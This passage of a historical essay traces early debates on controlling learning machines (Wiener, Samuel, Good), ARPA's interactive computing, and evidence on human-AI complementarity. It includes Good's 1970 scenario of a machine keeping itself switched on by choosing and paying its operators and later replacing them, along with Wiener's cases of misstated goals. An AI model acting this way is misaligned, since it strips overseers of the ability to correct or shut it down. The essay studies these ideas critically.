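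Wiener rejected the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put in. He also rejected a conclusion he thought many people drew from it, that people can interfere at any time with a machine they have built. Samuel answers some of the arguments in Wiener's article much better than others, so they need to be separated.

### The program that beat its maker

In the simplest game-playing program Wiener describes, the programmer lists what matters in a position, such as pieces and freedom of movement, and gives each factor a fixed weight. The program scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score. A learning program also stops from time to time to search its past games for the weights that best separate wins from losses. It then plays on with the new weights.

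Suppose a program can save a threatened piece and lose two points of mobility, or give up the piece and gain two points of mobility. If a piece is worth 5 points, saving it scores −2 and giving it up scores −3, so the program saves it. If past games lead the program to lower the value of a piece to 3, giving it up scores −1, so the program sacrifices it. The programmer chose which factors to score, but did not choose the new weight or the sacrifice.

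According to Wiener, by 1960 such programs could beat their programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, though they were still clumsy in the endgame and played chess only at the level of a fair amateur. He concluded that they had escaped their makers' "completely effective control". This loss of control was modest, because Samuel could still switch off the computer even though he could no longer foresee its moves.

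Samuel may also have caught up for a while. Wiener said in a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, that the program beat its inventor until he learned a little more about checkers. That October, Burck reported in *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) that it now beat Samuel consistently. Wiener took the contest seriously enough to compare it with the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*. In *God and Golem, Inc*, he reads both as stories in which God plays a game against one of his own creatures and might lose.

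### Knowing when to stop

Wiener accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he worried that this understanding might come only after the machine had finished its work. A driver who understands cars well will still hit a wall if he reacts too slowly. In the same way, people's criticism of a machine's work may be correct but come too late to change anything.

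This argument doesn't require machines to be cleverer than people. Wiener expected the brain to remain better than the machine at some level for a long time, though he thought that level would keep rising. So he shared Licklider's view that people and computers have different strengths, but he saw the computer's speed as a danger as well as a strength.

Besides the problem of speed, Wiener warned that a person may have a working switch and not know when to use it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles still work but the patient can no longer sense his body's position and so cannot stand up. His other example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

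Suppose the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day and customers buy 60,000. An owner who counts the stock every week finds 280,000 spare bottles and stops the line. An owner who first sees the figures after six months finds more than 7 million. Either owner could have stopped the factory on any day, and it ran slowly enough for a person to follow. Timely information can therefore matter as much as an off switch, even with slow machines.

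### Clever slaves and literal wishes

Wiener also compared machines to slaves. A slaveholder wants a slave clever enough to be useful and obedient enough to be safe, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters.

I find no evidence for this in the article beyond the comparison itself, which is doubtful. A slave has wishes of his own, which his master suppresses, and it is not obvious that a machine has any. But part of the argument holds even if machines have no wishes. An assistant is most useful when it can choose methods its master would not have thought of, and a master who can't judge those methods has to trust them.

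Wiener's last argument concerns badly stated purposes. He retells W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then brings him that sum as consolation for the son's death in the machinery. The talisman grants the wish as stated, and the father had not thought to add that his son must not be harmed.

Wiener's most serious example was a learning machine for nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real wars, so the programmers would have to use war games with artificial rules for winning. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, Wiener wrote, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. In the U.S. News & World Report interview, he called programming of this kind "top-level foolishness". He wanted computers to show the results of pushing the button under many circumstances,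 and especially when not to push it.

The war machine has the same fault as the program that designed a building without windows. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes an essay Wiener drafted for the *New York Times* in 1949, in which he already predicted that machines would do what people asked rather than what they ought to have asked. Researchers are still working on how to specify goals correctly.

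### The same pairing, with the opposite expectation

Wiener expected disaster wherever "two agencies essentially foreign to each other" are coupled for a common purpose and communicate that purpose incompletely. He expected their differences to cause misunderstandings. Licklider described the same kind of pairing, between "dissimilar organisms", but expected the differences to make it stronger.

Both Licklider and Wiener knew that communication between people and machines could fail. Licklider treated the language gap as an engineering problem that would delay the partnership, while Wiener worried more that the partnership would go ahead before anyone had solved it.

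Licklider and Wiener differ on speed in a similar way. Time-sharing was a good answer to Licklider's worry about the cost of an idle computer, but it does not make the person using it think any faster. If the computer acts on the world while that person is thinking, he may still intervene too late, as Wiener warned.

Wiener's warning was also conditional, since he asked people to be "quite sure" of the purpose when they use a machine they cannot effectively interrupt once it has started. That condition fits Licklider's hurried military commander much better than his scientist, who can correct a misunderstanding at the next step. Whether Wiener or Licklider was right about pairing people with computers therefore depends partly on how much time the person has.

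### Samuel's reply

Samuel replied in *Science* on September 16, 1960. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that, except for an occasional malfunction, only what people put into a machine comes out. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, he wrote, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified.

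His own program is a good example. It went over old games because he had written a routine for that, and it played to win because he had defined winning. Its moves surprised him, but they served no purpose beyond the one he had given it. If a machine has no purposes of its own, anyone who fears that it will turn against its maker has misunderstood what it is.

Samuel applied this to much more capable machines too. He told Burck that programs would one day change their own rules, change the way they changed them, and even design more powerful computers. But someone would first have to show the machine how, which would require people to understand more than before, so people would stay in control. The abstract of his earlier article, *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962), called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

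Samuel allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently of people. Researchers were already building devices whose connections grew stronger after successful responses, much as they supposed happened in the brain. According to Burck, Samuel thought a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck also gives an estimate of more than $1 quintillion for the parts, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection, but his own figures of 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each come to about $10.5 billion. The exception deserved more attention than Samuel gave it, since today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks, which learn by adjusting their connections.

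Samuel ended by writing that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Some of his colleagues willingly accepted the second option. Burck reports that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, held that a person is no more or less determinate than a computer. In their view, genes and experience program people, yet nobody concludes from this that people have no purposes.

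### What the reply answers

Samuel's reply is strongest against the comparison with slavery. A slave resists because he wants something else, and a machine without a will has no reason to resist. Wiener had said much the same in a 1952 paper that Samuel later quoted, attributing the danger of machines to "our own stupidities and shortcomings" rather than to any independent will (Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*).

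The reply only half answers the argument from learning. Every move followed from Samuel's program and the games it had played, but Samuel put in the method of learning without knowing what the program would learn, and he couldn't have predicted its moves. The phrase "nothing comes out which has not been put in" blurs this distinction. As Ashby's reasoning implies, the extra skill had to come from somewhere, and much of it came from the record of play.

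Samuel's explanation of the program's success supports Wiener's point about speed. He told Burck that the computer won because it could do in a few seconds a detailed analysis that would take a person years. That removes the mystery from the win, but it also means nobody could check the analysis before the next move.

The arguments about speed, information and misstated purposes don't depend on the machine having a will. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner asked. On Samuel's account the problem is, if anything, worse, because a machine whose only purposes come from its programmer can't be relied on to supply one the programmer forgot.

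Samuel could answer that this is human error and that the remedy is better instructions. That seems right about who is to blame, and Wiener would largely have agreed. In the U.S. News & World Report interview, Wiener blamed intellectual laziness and the worship of gadgets, and said that if people let machines become smarter than they were, it would be suicide rather than assassination. But better instructions next time don't help an owner who discovers the mistake after going bankrupt.

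The journalist Burck replied more directly to the argument about speed. David Johnson and Arthur Kobler had warned in *Science* that military computers might react before the people nominally in charge had time to judge. Burck answered that experts were already studying the problem, and that any company that left its decisions to a machine would lose to smarter competitors. His first point is fair but limited. Competition could also have the opposite effect, because a company that waits for a person to decide may lose to one that doesn't.

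### Good's proviso

While Wiener and Samuel mostly argued about machines that people design, the British statistician I. J. Good considered machines that design other machines, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one, and so on. Good predicted that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

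Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to an article in Gizmodo, people who quote the passage usually leave out this condition and the paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Together they make Good harder to classify as an optimist or a pessimist, because he thought people needed the machine and might not be able to control it.

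How explosive the process would be depends on whether each redesign is harder than the last. Suppose, as in the example of Engelbart's group, that the first redesign takes 12 months and each one increases working speed by 20 per cent. If every redesign requires the same amount of work, the total time never exceeds 72 months, however many there are. If each requires 20 per cent more work than the last, every redesign takes 12 months, and progress continues at a steady 20 per cent a year. Good's definition implies that the machine could design a better one, but not whether each redesign would take more work.

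Engelbart's researchers were to judge every round themselves, whereas Good's machine would take over the designing and people would keep control only through what it told them. Good's proviso that the machine must tell people how to control it is close to circular, because the machine must already be under enough control to answer honestly. People would also have trouble checking the answer if the machine far surpassed them. This objection is stronger than Wiener's point about intelligence and subservience because it doesn't assume that the machine resents its position.

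Samuel would have objected to the first step, because he thought people had to understand more to build such a machine. His checkers program only partly supports that view, since he needed to understand how a program could learn but didn't need to play better checkers than it did.

### What would have counted as evidence

None of the three proposed a test that could prove him wrong, so we have to infer their standards from their examples. Wiener would presumably have accepted as evidence any case in which a machine followed its instructions and people understood the harm too late. Of his own examples, only the checkers machine was real, and it had harmed nobody. The factory and the war machine were hypothetical, and the talisman was fiction. A record of people noticing such mistakes in time, including with machines that learn and act much faster than they do, would have counted against him.

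Samuel's claim about intentions is harder to test. A purpose that nobody could trace to a program would refute it, but he counted anything derived from the programmer's rules as a subsidiary intention and set malfunctions aside, so almost nothing a computer did could count against the claim. Two decades later, he appealed to results instead. He wrote that Wiener, who died in 1964, had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation, and that computers' large contribution to progress had shown Wiener's fears to be mostly unjustified. This is reasonable evidence about the computers of 1981, but weaker evidence about fast learning machines in charge of important decisions, because there were few of those to observe.

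Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century (Good). Nobody did, which counts against his forecast but not against his argument about what such a machine could do. Evidence about whether the machine would be docile would be harder to get, because its behaviour before it had much power might reveal little about its behaviour afterwards.

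Good seems to have seen this himself. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the subject, lukeprog (2012) quotes a 1970 paper in which Good explained why people could not rely on switching the machine off. It might recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, and choose older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. Good advised people to watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians, but in the early stages its advice to pay experienced operators well would look sensible.

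## How did the idea spread, and what was left out on the way?

In October 1962 Licklider became head of a computing office at the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), where he had government money to spend on his own idea. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, President Eisenhower had created the agency to fund risky military research. Later writers trace much of modern computing to Licklider's office, and through it to the 1960 paper. Some of these links are documented by grants and job moves, while others are only resemblances that people noticed afterwards.

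### The office at ARPA

ARPA wanted someone to run research on command and control, the systems that commanders use to follow a battle and give orders. Licklider told its director, Jack Ruina, that the problem was how people and computers interact, and Ruina agreed. Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that he then got Pentagon officials to say "interactive computing" instead of "command and control" whenever he could, until they seemed to believe interactive computing was his job.

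Licklider remembered a budget of about $14 million, with half or more already committed to the System Development Corporation in California. The company had a large computer left over from the SAGE programme, and he hated to see it run as a batch processor. With ARPA's support, the company converted the machine to time-sharing. Licklider also funded Project MAC at MIT, which combined time-sharing with graphics and other research. According to Kita, eight of the first nine organisations he supported worked on time-sharing.

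The best evidence that Licklider's own ideas shaped the programme comes from Kita. She found that the 1961 study behind the office called for better communication between people and machines but never mentioned time-sharing. She traces the choice of time-sharing to the shared "thinking centers" in Licklider's 1960 paper.

Licklider claimed little credit for the results. He told Aspray and Norberg that two years was too short to do anything significant, so he took over projects that others had started and got them ready to demonstrate. The Navy's research office, for example, had already backed time-sharing at MIT. According to Pelkey (1988), in *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett (J.C.R.) interview*, he "consistently deflects any special place in history". He was modest and may have understated his role, but the Navy's funding did come before his.

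Licklider was prouder of the people he had found. One of them, Robert Taylor, took up his ideas, ran the office from 1966 and started the Arpanet, a forerunner of the Internet. According to Russell, Taylor got a million dollars for it in a 20-minute conversation. Many of the researchers Taylor funded didn't want to join, and the office had to make them. Kita doubts that the Arpanet carried out Licklider's plan, because Licklider had imagined large central systems and the Arpanet's designers chose a distributed network.

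### Engelbart's laboratory and the personal computer

Engelbart developed his idea independently of Licklider. He had read Bush's memex article while in the Navy, and by 1951 he was imagining himself working with a computer through a display (Barnes, 1997, *Douglas Carl Engelbart*). The Air Force helped pay for his 1962 report.

Licklider began funding Engelbart in early 1963, but his terms slowed Engelbart down. Engelbart wanted his own computer with an interactive workstation. Licklider instead asked him to connect a display to the time-shared machine in Santa Monica, hundreds of miles away. Engelbart later called that first year "very unproductive", in a passage that Kita quotes.

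By early 1968 Engelbart's group could hold a meeting through a computer. *The Computer as a Communication Device*, a joint paper by Licklider and Taylor that appears in the Digital Systems Research Center's *In Memoriam* (1990), describes one they attended. The participants sat around a square of tables, five to a side, with six television monitors in the middle. They had put their outlines and files into the computer beforehand, so a speaker could call up the details behind any point, and anyone could use a mouse to point at the text on everyone's screen. Licklider and Taylor thought the group had done a week's work in two days. This was only their impression, and both had run the office that funded Engelbart.

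In December 1968 Engelbart demonstrated his system at a computer conference in San Francisco. Barnes writes that it included the mouse, a screen divided into windows, links between documents, and tools for working together at a distance. She says the industry mostly ignored his vision, then spent 20 years putting his ideas into practice without realising it. If companies really were unaware of this, their work is better described as resembling his than as influenced by it.

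The idea also spread directly through Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). Several of Engelbart's researchers moved there in the early 1970s, and Taylor ran its computer science laboratory. PARC built personal computers with windows and mice, and Apple's Macintosh made that kind of machine familiar from 1984.

The idea spread without the training that was meant to accompany it. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts* stresses that technology was not the main focus of Engelbart's research, and that he found people's methods, skills and organisations much harder to change than their tools. The institute promotes his work, and its claim that he sparked the Information Age is generous, but his 1962 report supports its account on this point. Thierry Bardini's history of the laboratory, *Bootstrapping* (2000), likewise emphasises that Engelbart expected users to develop along with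 their tools, whereas later designers wanted machines that people could use with little training. This made computers far more popular, but it left out part of what was supposed to enable a person to direct the system.

### How AI and interaction research drifted apart

Licklider's office also paid for artificial intelligence research. Four of the first nine organisations it funded received money for AI, including Marvin Minsky's group at MIT and John McCarthy's at Stanford, and Licklider insisted that Project MAC include AI research. That fits his 1960 paper, in which machines eventually think better alone. Kita adds that AI could have improved the partnership between people and computers in the meantime. But Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that Minsky and McCarthy mainly saw interaction as a convenient way to write AI programs.

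AI and the study of human-computer interaction then grew into separate fields, for reasons described in *AI and HCI* (Grudin, 2009). AI researchers wanted to build a rival to human intelligence, which required expensive computers and patient government sponsors. Interaction researchers wanted to improve products that were about to reach a mass market, often for companies that expected quick results. Most founders of AI were mathematicians, who liked problems with exact rules. Interaction research came out of psychology, and its practitioners tested their designs on people.

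Forecasts that machines would soon match human intelligence widened the gap, because anyone who believed them had little reason to work on screen layouts in the meantime. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years.

The fields also competed for money and students. Grudin finds that interaction research did best during "AI winters", when sponsors lost patience with AI. British AI funding almost disappeared after a critical report in 1973, and ARPA ended a large speech-understanding programme in 1975. Over the next few years, several major interaction laboratories opened. Governments began spending heavily on AI again in the 1980s, and MCC, an American research consortium, turned down some interaction projects because they did not promise a tenfold gain in productivity.

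This seesaw fits the 1970s and 1980s better than the 1960s. Grudin's early example is Sketchpad, a drawing program that Ivan Sutherland wrote at MIT. Grudin says Sutherland got access to the computers because enthusiasm for AI had faded and their managers were looking for new uses. But Kita quotes Wesley Clark, who designed the computers, as saying he built them for interactive use from the start. Engelbart's demonstration also came when AI funding was high. That funding is hard to measure separately, since Grudin's example of lavish support for AI is the budget of Project MAC, which also paid for time-sharing and graphics.

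The journalist John Markoff popularized the division as "AI versus IA" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2015), with McCarthy's laboratory on one side of Stanford and Engelbart's on the other. Stefik reports that Markoff also thought combining the two was a promising next step. The contrast is useful for describing what each laboratory wanted to build, but it can give the impression of two movements with separate origins, even though Licklider's office funded both laboratories.

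### Vision, money or hardware?

Historians disagree about how much the visions mattered. Stefik notes that histories by Mitchell Waldrop and Walter Isaacson treat the vision and leadership of Licklider and Taylor as the driving force, while other accounts emphasise cheaper and faster semiconductors. Taylor, who was not a neutral observer, wrote in his preface to the 1990 memorial volume that everyone who uses interactive computing owes Licklider a great debt.

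Russell gives more credit to Cold War science policy. After Sputnik, politicians and scientists broadly agreed that the government should fund research generously and leave researchers alone, which gave people like Licklider room to pursue their own aims. His office, which had less than 5 per cent of ARPA's budget in 1963, was also too small to attract much scrutiny.

Paul Edwards goes further in *The Closed World*, arguing that Cold War military goals shaped both computers and how people thought about them. Even so, he calls the 1960 paper the "universally cited founding articulation" of the movement for interactive computing, in a line Russell quotes. But a paper can be universally cited because it expresses what many people already want, so the citations don't show how much it influenced the movement.

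Licklider and Taylor's own figures readily support the case for hardware. In 1968 they put one person's share of a computer's processor at $5 an hour and said that such costs had been halving at least every two years. At that rate, the same processing would have cost about 2 cents an hour by 1984. Nobody would then need to share a processor to save money, and the separate machine Engelbart had asked for would become normal.

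People would have ended up at terminals even without Licklider. The biographical entry *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett* lists airline reservations and air traffic control among the direct applications of SAGE. The reservation system Sabre was interactive, but it wasn't much of a partnership in thinking because, as Kita points out, everyone followed the same fixed procedure.

Licklider's ideas are the most convincing explanation for why an office for command and control spent so heavily on time-sharing, which had not been requested in its founding study. Cold War budgets explain why there was so much money and semiconductors how the results reached ordinary desks, but neither explains why the office chose time-sharing.

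### What happened to the time limit

In 1960 Licklider expected people to lead only for an interim period. His 1968 paper with Taylor sets no such limit. In it, they propose a personal software assistant and describe programs as "supplementary to one's own capabilities, rather than competitive". They joke that unemployment will disappear because everyone will be busy debugging. Their main worry is that only a favoured few will get access.

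The paper is about communication, so it had little reason to discuss machines taking over. Twenty years later, Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that he had expected a considerable "interval" before machines took over, in which working with computers would be essential, and he gave no sign of having changed his mind.

Taylor's preface doesn't mention the limit either. He calls the 1960 paper a guide for decades of research. The omission is weak evidence that anyone wanted to hide the limit, since the preface is a two-page tribute and readers of the Digital Systems Research Center volume could find the passage about the interim a few pages later.

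Stefik changes the meaning more. He calls close partnership Licklider's "long-term vision", although in 1960 Licklider expected the partnership to come first and machines to dominate in the long term. Stefik also writes that people and computers would formulate goals together, though elsewhere he correctly says that people would set them.

Others kept Licklider's time limit on symbiosis. Grudin quotes his line about 10 or 500 years and remarks that the people Licklider funded were at the optimistic end of that range. Sutherland, who took over the ARPA office in 1964, was blunter than Licklider. In a passage that Kita quotes, he asks what would become of a laboratory where computers help mathematicians prove theorems if a machine learned to prove them by itself, and answers, "It's useless." He predicted that in the distant future, systems pairing a person with a machine would give way to computers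 that sense and act on the world directly. Licklider thought that choosing Sutherland might have been the best thing he did at ARPA.

Later writers seem to have kept different parts of the 1960 forecast. Many AI researchers kept the prediction that machines would eventually outdo people at thinking, but expected it to happen sooner. People who wrote about partnership often left that prediction out. This pattern comes from a handful of texts, and Grudin, himself an interaction researcher, is an exception.

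Companies now use the language of partnership to sell AI. IBM and Microsoft have both done so without putting a time limit on the partnership. IBM first published its principles for AI in 2017, describing the technology's purpose as augmenting human intelligence. Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub released a programming assistant called Copilot in 2021, and in 2023 Microsoft extended the name to its office software, telling customers they would decide what to keep, change or discard.

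The companies' wording clearly resembles Licklider's and Engelbart's, but that alone can't show that they got the idea from them. A firm that sells AI to employers has its own reasons to say that the AI will help their staff rather than replace them. IBM's version is closer to Engelbart's than to Licklider's, because it makes helping people the purpose of the technology.

"Copilot" is an imperfect name for the computer partner Licklider described in 1960. That computer was subordinate because of its limited abilities, whereas a human copilot can fly the aircraft alone and is subordinate to the captain because of rank.

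## Did people and machines keep complementary strengths?

A company that sells AI as a partner for its customers' staff assumes that the staff add something the AI lacks. Complementarity also requires that a person and a machine do better together than either does alone, and partners with different strengths can still hinder each other.

### The Fitts list

Nine years before Licklider's paper, ten American psychologists drew up what became the standard list of human and machine strengths. They were advising the board that planned new air traffic control equipment, and one of them, Paul Fitts, edited the report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951).

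| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light and sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
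| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The psychologists used "inductive reasoning" to mean forming a new principle from a mass of data, such as the original idea behind Einstein's theory. A machine could work out what followed from a theory, but nobody had built one that could think of the theory. The psychologists compared people only with "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what engineers might build later.

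The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan attacked the Fitts list in 1963. He wanted to know why, as two experienced observers had just concluded, ten years of research had produced no adequate method for dividing work between people and machines. Jordan accepted the facts in the list. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) quotes his objection that "to the extent that man becomes comparable to a machine" he is replaceable by one. If an engineer describes an air traffic controller's job as reading so many aircraft heights a minute with so few errors, that description is also a specification for a machine, and sooner or later someone will build one that meets it.

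Jordan thought designers should ask how people and machines complement each other, since people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible. Fitts had already come to share some of Jordan's doubts. In 1962 he wrote that anyone who understood how a person performs a function could presumably build a device that did it as well or better, so a machine's failure at a task showed only our ignorance of psychology. He called his own attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

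De Winter and Dodou defend the list by arguing that it credits people with abilities, such as inductive reasoning, that nobody could describe mechanically. That defence works only while machines lack those abilities, and they themselves mention that machine learning had brought inductive reasoning to computers. Jordan's alternative has the same weakness, because a machine that is both consistent and flexible no longer needs a flexible human partner.

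### Whose judgement to use

The Fitts report also had a rule for dividing decisions among people, which was to let the best-informed person decide. A pilot knows how much fuel is left and whether ice is forming on the wings, while a controller on the ground knows the traffic and weather over a wide area. The rule works well when everyone can tell in advance who knows what, but it is harder to apply when a person and an AI have judged the same case and disagree.

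Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. A person reviews all of them and overrides it 120 times, correcting 50 errors but changing 70 right answers to wrong ones. The pair scores 900 + 50 − 70 = 880, worse than the AI alone. Yet she caught half of the AI's errors, so she clearly has knowledge it lacks. If she had overridden it in only those 50 cases, the pair would have scored 950.

In general, overrides help when the person is right more often than the AI in the cases she chooses to override. Her accuracy in other cases doesn't matter, so someone who is usually worse than the AI can still improve on its results if she knows when to override it.

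Improving on an AI's answers by overriding it gets harder as the AI improves. If each case has only two possible answers, overriding helps only when the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases a person overrides. Errors in those cases must be more than five times as common as usual if the AI errs 10 per cent of the time, and more than 50 times as common if it errs 1 per cent of the time. At the 1 per cent rate, a person who overrides 120 cases in 1,000 can correct at most 10 errors and will spoil at least 110 right answers.

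Counting correct answers treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose the AI is reading X-rays, and each override sends a patient it had judged healthy for another scan. The person then finds 50 cancers but orders 70 needless scans, and most people would accept that trade even though the score falls to 880. When some mistakes are worse than others, overrides help if they prevent more harm than they cause.

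### Chess teams

Chess was the favourite example of complementarity. In June 1998 Garry Kasparov, who had lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue the year before, played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, each consulting a computer during the games. They drew 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. In a 2010 essay for the *New York Review of Books*, Kasparov explained that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. No computer played alone, so the match could not show whether a person with a computer was stronger than a computer.

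A 2005 "freestyle" tournament on the website Playchess did allow that comparison, because people and computers could enter in any combination. According to Kasparov, teams of people and machines dominated even the strongest computers. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three computers and finished ahead of grandmasters with computers of their own. Kasparov credited their skill at getting their machines to analyze the important positions deeply, which he said made up for their weaker chess.

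*Getting the right human-machine mix* (Collins, 2017) remarked that the story "now seems to be everywhere", but by then it was going out of date. In 2005 chess programs calculated superbly but sometimes misjudged long-term plans, and a good player could notice these mistakes. Programs have since improved at both, partly by using neural networks. The best are now so much stronger than the world champion that a person who overrules one is nearly always wrong.

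Teams of this kind survive mainly in correspondence chess, where the rules allow computers and a player can take days over a move. A player can still decide which lines the programs should analyse and for how long, but almost all top-level games end in draws, so these decisions rarely win games. People and machines had complementary strengths in chess for ten or twenty years, depending on where one puts the end, while Licklider had guessed 15 years for thinking in general.

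### A hundred experiments

Freestyle chess tournaments covered only one game and were not controlled experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides broader evidence from experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together on the same task. The researchers screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 370 separate results from 106 experiments dating from January 2020 to June 2023.

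To combine results in different units, they used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A positive number in the table means the pair did better than the comparison.

| Comparison | *g* | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
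| The same, in tasks of deciding | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in tasks of creating | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people did better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI did better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI helped people, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The first row measures augmentation in roughly Engelbart's sense, and the second tests for complementarity. A company that reports only the first can truthfully say that its AI improves its staff's performance, even if the AI would do better without them.

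In deciding tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, and in creating tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds was statistically significant, but the gain in creating tasks was not, because only 34 of the results came from them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creating usually mixes inspiration, where people may do better, with much routine filling-in that an AI can do. In most deciding tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person picked one. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. The average effect in those three was positive, but they are too few to support a conclusion.

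In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision, so the override condition applies directly. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, an AI was 73 per cent accurate at detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 per cent accurate, and the two together were 69 per cent accurate, so people spoiled more of the AI's answers than they corrected. When the same researchers used the same design for identifying birds in pictures, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time and the two together 90 per cent, so people corrected more answers than they spoiled. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

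Showing people how confident the AI was, or why it gave its answer, made no significant difference on average. This counts against the common hope that better explanations will make people better judges of AI.

The main result warrants some caution. It excludes tasks that neither partner could do alone, where a partnership might help most. The comparison is also strict, because an employer often doesn't know beforehand whether the person or the AI will do better, and taking the higher of two measured averages slightly overstates the winner's performance. Results varied a great deal between experiments, and chance explained almost none of that variation. The search for studies ended in June 2023, so it found very little work with language models like today's.

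### Doctors and language models

In a randomised trial that Goh and colleagues published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2024, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases and justified their answers. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors with GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so those who had it gained very little from a tool that did better on these cases. The researchers had written GPT-4's instructions carefully, whereas the doctors got no training in using it, so some of the gap between GPT-4 alone and the doctors using it may reflect better prompting.

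A larger study, published in 2025, found the opposite. *Human-AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* combined 40,762 sets of diagnoses by doctors with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases. Groups that mixed doctors and models were more accurate than single doctors, groups of doctors, single models and groups of models. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* explains that doctors and models make systematically different errors, which cancel out. If three doctors tend to overlook the same rare disease, a fourth will probably overlook it too, but a model may catch it.

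These findings are compatible because the doctors had different roles. In the trial, one doctor saw the model's answer and made the decision. In the larger study, a formula pooled all the answers, so the doctors' knowledge improved the result without any doctor having to judge whether to believe the model.

In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested teams of people and language models on predicting the results of neuroscience studies, a task where the models already did better than people. Each team member stated how confident it was, and a formula gave more weight to the more confident answers. Adding people improved the teams even though the people were worse on their own. This worked only when the members found different questions hard and their confidence matched how often they were right.

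Pooling therefore restores complementarity but takes some authority away from people. In the trial, each doctor could reject the model's diagnosis, while in a pool a doctor has one vote among several and can be outvoted. Pooling also needs cases that arrive as text with a definite question. On a hospital ward, someone first has to decide what to ask the patient, and none of these studies tested that.

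### Who has the ideas?

Licklider wanted people to formulate the hypotheses while computers did the "routinizable work" that prepared the way for insight. This division of labor still fairly described mathematics in the autumn of 2025. That September, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper but could "help you get unstuck if you otherwise know what you're doing" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

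The description did not stay accurate for long. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reported in February on four physicists who were stuck on a problem about gluons, the particles that bind quarks together. One OpenAI model proposed an answer, and another proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week working through the solution, checking the calculations by hand and writing it up. Later in the year, according to Scientific American, two groups submitted proofs of the same result on the same day, and both credited the core ideas to the same OpenAI model. A researcher from each group had heard the question at an institute earlier that month.

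The two clearest cases come from the autumn of 2026. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted two assumptions on which much of their field rested. One concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps for *n* numbers, and researchers had assumed that no method could lower the exponent. The new method takes about *n*<sup>1.9992</sup> steps. For a million numbers that saves roughly 1 per cent, if other factors are equal, so the result matters because it refutes the assumption, not because of the added speed.

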